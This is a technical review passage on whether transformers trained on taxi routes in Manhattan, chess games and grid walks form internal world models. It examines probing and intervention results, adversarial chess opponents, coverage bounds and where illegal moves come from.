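Two results suggest that the number of training steps isn't the main cause. Vafa and colleagues trained the noisy-path model for five passes over its data, or 8.4 billion tokens in total, and the random-walk model for one pass over 4.7 billion tokens. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a model on the shortest paths for 30 passes, or about 3.6 billion tokens. It still scored only 0.11 on compression, and 69% of its rides were valid with 1% detours. Training it to predict several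 tokens ahead, with extra penalties to keep its internal predictions consistent, raised these scores to 0.14 and 73% at best. However, the extra training in both cases repeated the same narrow data instead of adding new routes, and nobody has compared equal numbers of distinct routes.

As in Othello, the model trained on random data has an advantage on the compression and distinction scores, because the test histories come from random walks and a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give most legal turns a probability near zero. The low scores of the two shortest-path models are therefore hard to interpret. The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 is more surprising, because any legal turn can occur in the random walks it was trained on.

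The random-walk model's compression score depends on the cut-off. It falls to 0.16 with a cut-off of 10% instead of 1%. With a cut-off of one in a million, it rises to 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11 because many illegal turns then count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues found no cut-off at which the model did well on every measure.

### Redrawing Manhattan from the model's routes

To see what map the routes implied, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate routes for 6,400 random origin–destination pairs, then tried to draw a street map on which those routes would be legal. Their algorithm places the intersections at their true locations and follows each route, adding real streets as long as the directions are legal. When a direction is illegal, it adds a false street leading to whichever intersection within half a mile lets the rest of the route continue furthest. In the main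 version, each intersection can have at most four outgoing streets.

The map drawn from the random-walk model's routes looks little like Manhattan. Some streets point in directions that contradict their labels, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. MIT described the result as evidence that a model can give near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

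A model with the right map might still produce a strange drawing if it sometimes made mistakes when writing down its routes. Vafa and colleagues tested this by taking correct routes and changing the label of a random direction in some of them, until 20% were faulty, the same share as the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's was, and they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

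The control includes only one kind of error, a single wrong label. After such an error, the rest of the route still fits the streets ahead, so the algorithm can repair it with a short false street. If a model instead tracks its position incorrectly, its later directions will fit some other intersection, and the algorithm has to draw a street to a place where they work. A model with a perfect map but poor position tracking could therefore produce a worse drawing than the control, even with the same number of faulty routes.

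The random pairs were also harder than the training pairs. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. The switch to random pairs can't fully explain the strange maps, because Vafa and colleagues got similar maps from 50,000 routes between pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs.

### The map inside the random-walk model

A map drawn from a model's routes cannot show whether the model's internal map is wrong or the model uses a correct one badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the activations of the large random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many rides at that point and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection a direction in activation space, which they call its feature. To decode the car's position, they checked which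 intersection's average was closest to the current activations.

At layer 18, this method found the right intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides. It was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The features also reflect the city's layout, since a linear function fitted to some intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of others almost exactly.

Beckmann and colleagues used a teleportation test to check whether the model uses these features. They placed the car one move from its goal. At layer 11, they subtracted the feature for the car's true intersection and added the feature for another intersection, also one move from the goal but requiring a different turn. If the edit moved the car in the model's internal representation, the model should choose the correct turn from the new position. It did so in 93% of 200 test cases, but in none without the edit and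 in only 8% when they used the features of random intersections. In a larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections and at least once for 99.3%.

A map also needs streets, and the features give the legal turns directly. When Beckmann and colleagues passed an intersection's average activations through the model's output layer, they recovered its exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test where each street leads, they inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise neutral prompt, fed the model a direction and measured which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes trained on ordinary rides did better, finding the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections held out of their training.

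The evidence is thus stronger for intersections and legal turns than for the connections between intersections. Still, about nine in ten of the map's connections can be recovered, which makes it very different from the drawing that Vafa and colleagues got from the same model. They were right that the routes the model allows don't match the real street network, but those routes don't show that its internal map is incoherent.

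The model tracks its position by building on earlier estimates. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position features from all past moves, decoding accuracy on rides of about 30 moves fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions restored it to 91.7%. Erasing information about the car's past turns had little effect. The model therefore doesn't retrace the whole route at every step, and an error in one position estimate can affect the next.

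The model also represents the direction of the goal, separately from the map. Without this "goal compass", only 23% of rides to distant goals arrived, down from 94%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Illegal turns and failures to arrive can therefore have different causes, but Vafa and colleagues' count of valid rides combines the two.

### How a correct map produces an illegal turn

The model's activations have 1,600 dimensions, but the features of 4,516 intersections lie mostly in a 244-dimensional subspace. That is too few dimensions for all the features to be at right angles to each other, so their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. The angle between an intersection's feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48°.

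At this angle the features interfere, so a car at one intersection also activates its neighbour's feature at about two-thirds of the strength. If the correct feature has a strength of 500, the neighbour's is about 335, and noise would have to add more than 165 to push it ahead of the correct one. If the correct feature drops to 250, the neighbour's falls to about 167, and half as much noise, little more than 80, is enough.

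Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have overlapping features. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical sets of legal turns, and for 91% of intersections the feature was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. Intersections near each other on the street map also have somewhat similar features, but legal turns matter more. A small error usually activates a similar feature, so the model tends to mistake the car's intersection for one with the same legal turns. It is then wrong about where the car is, but its next turn is still legal. The positions it recorded over the last few moves can correct the estimate before the error does any damage.

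Beckmann and colleagues repeated Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing experiment with new rides between random pairs of intersections, which they call the stress test. The model reached its goal on 81% of rides and made an illegal turn on 8.5%. Most of the rest presumably stayed on real streets but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. Across the test, the current intersection could be read from the activations 99% of the time. The illegal turns came from the rare moments when the signal for the true position was weak and the noise was high. The table gives the four types of failure they found among 1,681 illegal turns, and the fraction by which removing the noise from the position features reduced the probability of an illegal turn.

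| Failure | Share of illegal turns | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with different legal turns becomes the most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The correct intersection is still the most active, but others add support for an illegal turn | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal nearly disappears and an unrelated intersection takes over | 63% |
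| Give-up slip | 16% | Late in a ride, a signal to stop becomes active and the noise is unusually high | 74% |

In another 6% of cases, the model gave illegal turns a total probability below one in a thousand, but random sampling picked one anyway. Strengthening the correct signal also worked, removing 56% of the illegal probability in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. Random edits of the same size had much less effect. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the correct signal and added noise in rides that were going well, the model began to choose illegal turns.

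They then added the feature of the correct intersection after every move in a ride, and the share of stress rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Some improvement was to be expected, because this repair gives the model the location it was getting wrong. But the improvement also shows that the rest of the network could use the correct location. If the model's map had the wrong streets around an intersection, giving it the car's location would not have produced legal turns.

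### Detours and compression as tests of position

In 10,000 rides with the lowest-ranked legal turn forced up to 75% of the time, Beckmann and colleagues found that a forced turn did not immediately damage the model's position estimate. The correct signal weakened no more after forced turns than after the model's own. The damage built up gradually, because the lowest-ranked turn usually leads away from the goal. After many such turns, the car had travelled a long way and was still far from its destination, on a route to which the model assigned a very low probability. The signal weakened in this situation, and 25.6% of the rides contained an illegal turn.

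The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In all 146, both histories decoded to the correct intersection at the point where the routes met. The failures came later, as the continuations took the car on long rides towards distant goals. A low score therefore may not mean that the model has two different representations of the intersection.

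To check this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away, although even at that distance the histories still decoded correctly in almost every case. Over the same range, illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand moves.

The score is very sensitive to this rise, because one rejected token in any of the 30 continuations fails the pair. For the nearest goals, 30 continuations of about 17 moves each contain on average only 0.03 illegal turns in total. For the farthest goals, at about 85 moves each, roughly half of the 30 would contain one. If the model allows an illegal turn after one history, it is unlikely to allow the same turn after the other, because the noise differs between the two.

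So the score of 0.50 mostly measures how often the model loses track of its position over a long ride, and is a poor measure of whether it treats two equivalent histories alike when they first reach the same position. This applies to the random-walk model; the other two models' scores may have different causes. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position throughout the test, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of successful rides in the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Both results are still well below perfect, so either the repair is incomplete or something besides losing track of position also causes failures.

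### A density ratio of at least 54

These situations are unusual because of where the training rides end. A random walk often ends near its start, even when it is long. The typical destination in training is 9 moves from the origin by the shortest route, compared with 32 in the stress test. The model still wanders there as it did in training, so it reaches states that are both deep (at least 60 moves already taken) and far (at least 20 moves still to go). These make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the stress test.

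We can estimate the coverage of the stress test from these two figures. If every deep-and-far state had a density ratio below 54, the group would make up less than 54 × 0.1% = 5.4% of the stress test. It makes up 5.4%, so at least one of these states must have a ratio of 54 or more. Because the 0.1% is rounded, the true ratio for the group could be anywhere from 36 to 108.

The change-of-distribution inequality then allows the illegal-turn rate per move to rise by a factor of at least 54. With goals 5 to 11 moves away, which is typical of training, Beckmann and colleagues found 0.10 illegal turns per thousand moves. If we take this as the training rate, the bound permits at least 5.4 per thousand in the stress test. The observed 8.5% is the share of rides with an illegal turn, so we need to convert it to a rate per move. An illegal turn ends the ride, so 1,000 rides contain about 85 illegal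 turns. If a stress-test ride lasts 70 moves on average, the rate is about 1.2 per thousand moves, well within the bound.

Coverage theory also correctly predicts where illegal turns concentrate. The deep-and-far states are 5.4% of the stress test but produce 57.4% of its illegal turns, so a move there is about 24 times as likely to be illegal as a move elsewhere in the test. If deep is defined more loosely, as at least 40 moves taken, such states make up 0.4% of ordinary rides, 15% of the stress test and 32% of the detour test. They are about 38 times as common in the stress test as in ordinary rides, and about 81 times as common in the detour test, which also has more rides with an illegal turn than the stress test.

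But the factor of 54 is a poor estimate of how much the errors increase. The rate would rise that much only if every illegal turn came from deep-and-far states, and 43% of them do not. If the illegal-turn rates inside and outside this group were the same in training as in the stress test, raising the group's share of states to 5.4% would increase the overall rate by a factor of only 2.2. The real increase is probably larger, since stress-test goals are farther away outside the group too, but we can't tell how much larger from the ratio alone.

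The ratio also doesn't identify which states fail. Deep-and-far states are rare in training as a group, but only about 1.3% of the moves in them are illegal if stress rides last 70 moves on average. Whether a move fails depends on the strength of the position signal and the noise at that moment. The signal is also weaker at intersections whose features overlap with many others, and that overlap depends on how the network arranged its features, not on how often a state occurs.

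Most position errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar features. In the large model, a wrong intersection is the most active at 1.5% of the steps in the stress test, and the model recovers within five moves in about two-thirds of these cases. Density ratios cannot measure this similarity between features, so two networks with the same training error and the same density ratios could arrange their features differently, and one would then make more illegal turns.

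The bound also doesn't show whether the model's map is correct. Its limit on the rate of illegal turns holds whether the model has the streets wrong or has lost track of its position. Either problem could have explained the poor routes, and only the measurements of activations distinguished between them.

The ratio also depends on whether we count depth, the number of moves taken so far. Depth is not part of the state, because the legal turns at an intersection don't depend on it. It matters only because the network's position signal depends on it. If we count only intersection and destination, many deep-and-far states may be quite common in training, at an earlier point in the ride. If we include depth, some ratios are infinite. No training ride is longer than 100 moves, so training cannot produce a car that has made 60 moves and is still 45 from its goal. Beckmann and colleagues let their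 stress rides run to 128 moves, which adds more such states. They also singled out the deep-and-far states after studying the failures, so the figure of 54 describes a known result and is not a prediction.

### Other datasets, other networks and earlier stages of training

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the two models trained on shortest paths and to two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues. Both smaller models have 48 layers and vectors of 384 numbers. One was trained only to predict the next token. The other was also trained to predict its next internal vector from the current one and the next token (next-latent prediction). In the table, "decoded" is the share of intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time, "teleported" is the share for which the edit worked in most cases, and "next intersection" is the accuracy of the street probes. The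 last column is the share of stress rides without an illegal turn.

| Model | Decoded | Teleported | Next intersection | Legal rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% |

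The evidence for a correct map thus comes from the random-walk models. By these measures, the models trained on shortest paths have a much poorer map, and Vafa and colleagues' conclusion may be right about them. The gap is partly due to the method used to read the car's position. In the shortest-path model, a trained probe read the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged features. But editing along the probe's directions moved the car less reliably than editing the averaged features, so much of what the probe reads may have little effect on the model's choice of the next turn.

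Beckmann and colleagues consider the type of data the most important influence on the map. But their datasets also differ in the number of distinct routes, as in the original experiment, so their comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity either. It does show that poor coverage may do harm in two ways. Training on narrow routes seems to leave a model without a usable map, while the random-walk model has the map but fails to track its position in situations that are rare in training.

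The three random-walk models learned from the same routes, so the training data cover the stress test equally well for all of them. Yet the large model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides, the small next-token model on 3.3% and the small next-latent model on 2.7%. The large model's map was about as good as the others', but at each step it activated a wrong intersection about three times as often as the small next-token model and six times as often as the next-latent one. Training time may explain some of these differences, since Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes over the data and Vafa and colleagues for one. It cannot explain the difference between the two small models, which had the same number of passes. In Teoh and colleagues' own test with 75% random detours, the small next-token model produced valid routes on 85% of rides and the next-latent model on 95%.

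Beckmann and colleagues also trained a small random-walk model from scratch and measured it at twelve points over 300,000 steps. It learned which turns were legal long before it could tell intersections apart. After 3,000 steps, the features gave the exact set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be decoded reliably. The model had mostly sorted intersections into groups with the same legal turns. The features then spread out, and the average angle between nearest neighbours grew from 29° to 46°. As intersections became distinct, the model's routes improved, and the share of stress rides without an illegal turn rose from 3% after 1,500 steps to 49% after 10,000 and 95% at the end.

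This run also showed weaknesses in two of the tests. After 200 steps, 98% of the model's stress rides contained an illegal turn, but it still scored 0.40 on compression because it gave the same wrong continuations after both histories. Scores on the steering test for streets fell late in training, while the probe results and the model's routes kept improving. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a high steering score as evidence that a model has learned the streets, but don't count a low score as evidence against it.

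They suggest that training on long rides to distant goals would reduce the failures. A direct test would replace some of the random walks with such rides of equal length, keeping the network and the number of tokens fixed. If coverage is the cause, illegal turns should become rarer late in these rides. The position signal should also stay strong there, which would show that the new data had fixed the mechanism behind the failures.

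## Chess: legal games built to force an illegal move

Random detours measure how well a model handles unusual inputs on average. Balogh and Jelasity tested chess models more strictly, by building opponents that search for legal games in which the model makes an illegal move. Their model trained on 10 million random games picks a legal move 99.86% of the time in new random games, but the strongest opponent forced it into an illegal move in 97.2% of games.

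### Soundness, models and opponents

Balogh and Jelasity require only soundness, meaning that the model must pick a legal move after every legal history. They don't also require it to recognise every legal move, because Mark Gold proved in 1967 that examples alone can't guarantee learning a language exactly, even one that a finite automaton can describe.

They trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each has 12 layers and 86 million parameters and was trained for three passes over its dataset. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

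The standard objective is next-token prediction. Each move is two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination, and a special token marks the end of the game. The legal-move objective trains the model to spread its probability evenly over every square with a movable piece, and then over every legal destination for the chosen piece. The other two objectives are these same two with an added board probe, which is trained along with the network and pushes it to represent the board in a form the probe can read.

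The opponents play White and always make legal moves. Each game begins with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's own training data. The opponent succeeds if the model picks an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's move:

- The strongest opponent tries each legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
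- The board-reading opponent plays the move that causes the largest error in the board probe.
- The detour opponent plays the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in Vafa and colleagues' test.
- The random opponent plays any legal move.
- The friendly opponent plays the legal move that the model considers most likely.

The table covers the six models trained only to predict the next token. The last two columns show results when each model samples from its four most probable tokens. The models usually do somewhat better when they always take the most probable token.

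| Training games | Legal moves on test games | Broke rules against random opponent | Broke rules against strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 human | 96.40% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| 8 million engine | 99.77% | 32.6% | 78.7% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 24.6% | 65.4% |

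About half of the strongest opponent's successes were wrongly predicted endings, a less dramatic failure than an illegal move. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, 44.5% of all games ended with an illegal move and 50.2% with a wrongly predicted ending. The opponent also succeeded in another 2.5% of games, which the published breakdown leaves unassigned. The model can't have learned to stop early from players who resigned, because every random game ends according to the rules. It isn't good at recognising the end of a game. When shown complete games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, it put the end token in the right place, and nowhere earlier, only 68% of the time.

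### Why choosing the input defeats an average

Accumulated error cannot explain the 97.2%. Games against the strongest opponent lasted 51.5 moves on average after the opening, and the model made about 26 of them. If 0.14% of its moves were illegal, it would make an illegal move in about 4% of games of that length.

An opponent that looks ahead does better because it can choose among many positions. Suppose White has 30 legal moves each turn, and 0.14% of the resulting positions lead to an illegal reply, independently of each other. An opponent that moves at random reaches 25 positions in 25 turns and gets an illegal reply in about 3% of games. An opponent that looks one move ahead checks all 30 moves each turn, or 750 positions, and finds at least one illegal reply in about 65% of games. This calculation doesn't assume that the model is worse in rare positions, so a high success rate for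 the strongest opponent is weak evidence that poor coverage causes the errors.

The real opponent does even better, perhaps because it also steers the game over several turns towards positions where the model is weak. Its success rate stayed at 95.8% when the model sampled its moves, although the opponent's search assumes that the model always plays its top choice. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the opponent finds whole regions of the game that the model handles badly, as well as isolated errors.

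A coverage bound has nothing useful to say about such an opponent. If the opponent can choose any target distribution Q, then

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = max over x of ℓ(x),

because it can put all the probability on the worst input. Suppose the model breaks the rules after one history whose training probability is one in a trillion. That mistake adds only one trillionth to the average training error. An opponent that forces this history every time produces an error rate of 100%, with a density ratio of a trillion. The change-of-distribution inequality still holds, but it allows any error rate at all.

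For a training error of 0.14%, the bound is uninformative once the density ratio reaches about 714. If each position has 30 legal moves, a particular sequence of two moves has a probability of 1/900 in random play. If the opponent and the model both choose their moves deterministically, the ratio therefore exceeds 714 two moves after the opening. Measuring coverage over board states would give smaller ratios, but the opponent could still steer towards the rarest states.

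The same difficulty arises outside games. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an adversary who finds a single misclassified example can repeat it, so no classifier that must always answer can have a guarantee against this. Their algorithm is allowed to abstain. It trains a classifier, takes a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and searches for another function that agrees with the classifier on the training data but often disagrees with it on the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. For suitable function classes, this guarantees few errors on any test distribution and few rejections on the training distribution. However, it may reject most of the test inputs.

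*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a loss of α to each abstention. If an adversary replaces a fraction γ of the test inputs, the loss is at most αγ plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Neither guarantee carries over directly to chess, where soundness requires a move after every history and the opponent presents positions one at a time.

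An opponent that is only trying to win can also expose rare errors. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asked language models to write the rules of games as code, then checked the code on random games. One game had a tie-break rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. A check of 40 random games would miss such a rule 36% of the time. Code that lacked the rule passed its check with perfect accuracy, but a program that planned with this code scored 40.4% against one that knew the full rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

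### More games and more varied games

Coverage theory predicts better when the experimenter, rather than an adversary, controls how unusual the games are. The comparisons between datasets come closer to meeting this condition, although the opponents still adapt to each model.

More training games helped for every objective. Among the next-token models trained on random games, the average game against the strongest opponent grew from 20.9 moves with 500,000 training games to 51.5 with 10 million. The error rate on ordinary games fell by a factor of 26, from 3.66% of moves to 0.14%, but the failure rate against the strongest opponent fell only by a factor of about 2.5, from about 9.5% of the model's moves to 3.8%. The extra data seem to have mostly removed errors in common positions.

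This fits the coverage account, but it could also result from longer training. Every model made three passes over its data, with 512 games per update. That comes to about 2,900 updates for the smallest datasets and 59,000 for 10 million games. Nobody has trained models on the small datasets for as many updates as the models on the large ones.

The two datasets of 500,000 games allow a comparison that was missing in Othello. On their own test games, the model trained on random games made legal moves 96.34% of the time, and the model trained on human games 96.40%. Both failed 99.8% of the time against the strongest opponent when they sampled their moves, which is too close to 100% to reveal a difference.

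The random opponent is more informative because its moves are typical of random training games but very unusual in human ones. The coverage account therefore predicts that the model trained on human games should fail more. When the models always played their top choice, the human-game model broke the rules in fewer games, 82.3% compared with 95.4%. But its games were also shorter, and the two models failed at nearly the same rate per move, about 2.5% for human training and 2.4% for random training, so the greater variety of random games gave no visible advantage at this size.

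The result fits the opening hypothesis of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that Othello-GPT did poorly on human games because it had too little data. It doesn't settle the question for Othello. Both small chess models still make many mistakes on ordinary games, and variety might matter more once a model has learned those games well.

Shorter games account for much of the human-game model's apparent robustness when trained on more data, because they leave it fewer moves in which to make a mistake. The random opponent succeeded in 10.7% of games against the model trained on 16 million human games, and in 67.3% against the one trained on 10 million random games. The two datasets contain similar numbers of moves, 1.14 billion and 0.97 billion. But games against the human-game model lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 107 for the random-game model, probably because a model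 that plays well soon checkmates a random opponent. If we count only the failures that Balogh and Jelasity classify as illegal moves, the human-game model made about 1.9 illegal moves per thousand and the random-game model about 1.7.

The legal-move objective helps to separate the effect of missing moves from that of missing positions, much like the experiment suggested for Othello. A model trained with this objective on 16 million human games picked a legal move 99.98% of the time on human test games, but against the random opponent it made about 2.3 illegal moves per thousand, roughly ten times its ordinary rate. Learning all the legal moves was therefore not enough to prevent these errors, as one would expect if the missing positions matter. However, some of the errors may have come very late in the game, where sequence length causes separate problems.

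### Random openings

The clearest support for the coverage account comes from changing the opening while keeping the model the same. Balogh and Jelasity started games by the next-token model trained on 16 million human games with random legal moves instead of human openings. The table shows how often each opponent got the model to make an illegal move when the model always played its top choice. The strongest opponent's figure for human openings is approximate because it comes from the increases that Balogh and Jelasity report.

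| Opening | Random opponent | Friendly opponent | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from human games | 10.7% | 28.7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 20.3% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 24.4% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 35.1% | 86.4% |

The architecture, weights and training data are the same in every row, and two of the three opponents succeed more often as the opening becomes less like human play. Coverage predicts this pattern. The bound can't predict the size of the increase, because the histories after a random opening almost never occur in human games.

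The friendly opponent is an exception at first. Its success rate after human openings was 28.7%, but 21.2 percentage points of that came from wrongly predicted endings. In 70% of the training games, the players stopped before the rules required it, usually because one of them resigned. Predicting an early ending therefore counts as an error in the test, but it may be a good prediction of what people do. Random openings may make these early endings less likely.

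The experiment also changes two things at once. With a 60-move opening, play begins later in the game and from a stranger position, and later positions may be harder even when they aren't strange. Testing openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves from human games would show how much of the increase comes from the later start.

*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* found that a model's win rate against Stockfish fell from 70% to 17% after 20 random opening moves, but a simple intervention restored a significant fraction of its playing ability. The model had therefore not lost the ability to play well in strange positions. It may have treated the random moves as evidence of weak players and predicted weak moves to match. This could explain the lost games but not illegal moves, since weak players' recorded moves are legal too.

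### Beyond move 150

Many of the models, especially those trained on large datasets with the legal-move objective, fail suddenly once a game passes 150 moves. No training game is that long. Length doesn't change which moves are legal on a given board, so these models seem to rely on length as well as on the board.

Training on these games rewards attention to length. Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves, so a history of 150 moves is always followed by the end token. The rule "end the game after move 150" is therefore never wrong on the training data, whatever is on the board.

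This late collapse accounts for much of the weaker opponents' success. The random opponent beat the model trained with the legal-move objective on 16 million human games in 91.4% of games. In the published breakdown, only 15.1% of games ended in an illegal move and 1.6% in a wrong prediction that the game was over. The average game lasted 132 moves after the ten-move opening, so most of the remaining failures probably came just past the limit.

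Poor coverage of long games can't be the whole explanation, because another architecture does better on them with the same training data. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more models with the LLaMA architecture, and some could still make legal moves after move 150, particularly those trained with the legal-move objective. The original models follow GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game never help to predict anything during training. LLaMA encodes the relative distances between tokens, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this is why it does better on long games. The LLaMA models are not sounder overall, and most of their errors come before move 150.

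*Chess-World-Model* separates the effects of unusual game length and unusual moves. Its models learn from 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. The largest ones got 99.95–99.99% of positions exactly right on human games, and 96.60–99.03% on random games cut to human lengths. One of them, a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet, scored 98.71% on the shortened random games but only 61.19% on the full-length ones. For this network, unusual moves lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and unusual length lowered it by about 38 more.

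### A readable board that barely helps

For the model trained on 10 million random games, training the board probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% of squares, or about three wrong squares per board, to 100.0% after rounding. It did not lower the strongest opponent's success rate, which was 97.2% without joint training and 97.6% with it. If the model made illegal moves because it lost track of the board, joint training should have helped.

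The results from random openings are slightly more favourable. For the model trained on 16 million human games, joint training reduced the strongest opponent's success rate after 60 random moves from 86.4% to 79.7%, and the random opponent's from 49.5% to 34.3%. Balogh and Jelasity call joint training's overall effect negligible, which is fair for most of the models but understates this improvement.

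The board-reading opponent, which attacked the board reading directly, caused large probe errors. But against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded less often than the random opponent, 54.1% compared with 67.3%. If the model had been following a wrong board, its illegal moves should have been legal on the board the probe decoded. Only 14.4% of them were, and 5.1% with joint training. In most cases, the model played an illegal move even though the decoded board was accurate enough to show that it was illegal.

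*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Probes perfectly separated legal boards from boards that no legal game can reach, but the models still proposed moves on the impossible boards. Their training did not reward them for rejecting a board, and differences in the number of pieces made part of the probes' task easy.

Coverage of the training games doesn't address this gap, because it doesn't measure whether the part of the network that chooses moves uses the information a probe can read.

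For each history, Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the board-reading loss and the move-prediction loss. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's activations would raise that loss fastest. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all 24 models, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 is a right angle. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

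That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The activations have 768 dimensions, so two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about ±0.04. The next-token loss also depends mostly on which legal move the player chose, so its gradient may carry little information about legality. This second objection is weaker for the legal-move objective, where the angles were just as large.

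The choice of layer is a bigger problem. All the probes read the last layer, which is followed only by the output step, so a board that is still readable there may be left over from earlier layers that did use it. In Othello, the edits that changed a model's moves were made in earlier layers, which could pass the edited board on to the rest of the network. A last-layer probe also reveals nothing about attention, which *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* interprets as the source of a causal model of the game. The chess results show that making the board readable at the end of the network does little to prevent illegal moves, but not that the network never uses a board.

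A model can use the right board and still break the rules. Two kinds of error were common in all the models. One was moving a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was because of a check. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and castling illegally. Either kind can come from a wrong board or from misapplying the rules to a correct one. Experimenters could separate these causes by writing the correct board into the middle layers during a game, much as Beckmann and colleagues restored the taxi's location. If the illegal moves then stopped, the model's board must have been wrong. If they continued even though the edit demonstrably controlled the model's other moves, the fault would lie in how the model applies the rules.

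## Grid worlds and walked scenes: exploration, goal-directed routes and unvisited areas

In the taxi experiments, the random walks far outnumbered the shortest paths, so the kind of route and the amount of data changed together. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared exploratory and goal-directed training in a much smaller world, with one million examples of each.

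### Three models on a 4 × 4 grid

The world is a grid of 16 places, and every training sequence gives them new random two-letter names. A walk reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The taxi models could store one map in their weights, whereas these models have to work out a new layout from each sequence. All three use the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters:

- The foraging model learned to predict every step of random walks 120 steps long.
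- The tour model reads a walk that visits all 16 places exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. It learned to produce a shortest path between them.
- The fine-tuned model is the tour model after further training on the same task, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of tours. These walks always include every place that a shortest path could need.

All three models do well on the grid they were trained on. The tour model found a shortest path every time after a 16-place tour, and the fine-tuned model did so more than 97% of the time after its random walks. The foraging model got the next step right more than 96% of the time after 30 steps of input.

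On 5 × 5 grids, the foraging model still predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly. For paths from one edge to the opposite edge, the tour model succeeded 3.6% of the time and the fine-tuned model 78%. Such a path takes four moves in the same direction, which is impossible on a 4 × 4 grid. The tour model also scored 0% whenever its input walk was longer or shorter than its training tours. The foraging model was scored on single steps and the others on whole paths, but this explains little of the gap. If each step had an independent 98.3% chance of being right, four in a row would be right about 93% of the time.

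A model could also score highly on single steps by always reversing its last move, which is legal on a grid of any size. The foraging model does favour reversing at first, and its predictions after two or three steps are all correct. Its accuracy then drops to 71% at around 11 steps and recovers as the preference for reversing fades to almost nothing, so reversing can't explain its later success.

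Poor coverage can't explain the drop at 11 steps, because every training walk begins with a context of that length. The foraging model performs worst on inputs that its training data cover fully. It is nearly perfect on larger grids, even though long walks there usually include movements that cannot occur in its training data.

### Where each model keeps its position

Linear probes on the foraging model's activations explain 15% of the variation in a place's coordinates at the first layer and 93% by layer 8. At layer 8, the directions for the two coordinates are almost at right angles.

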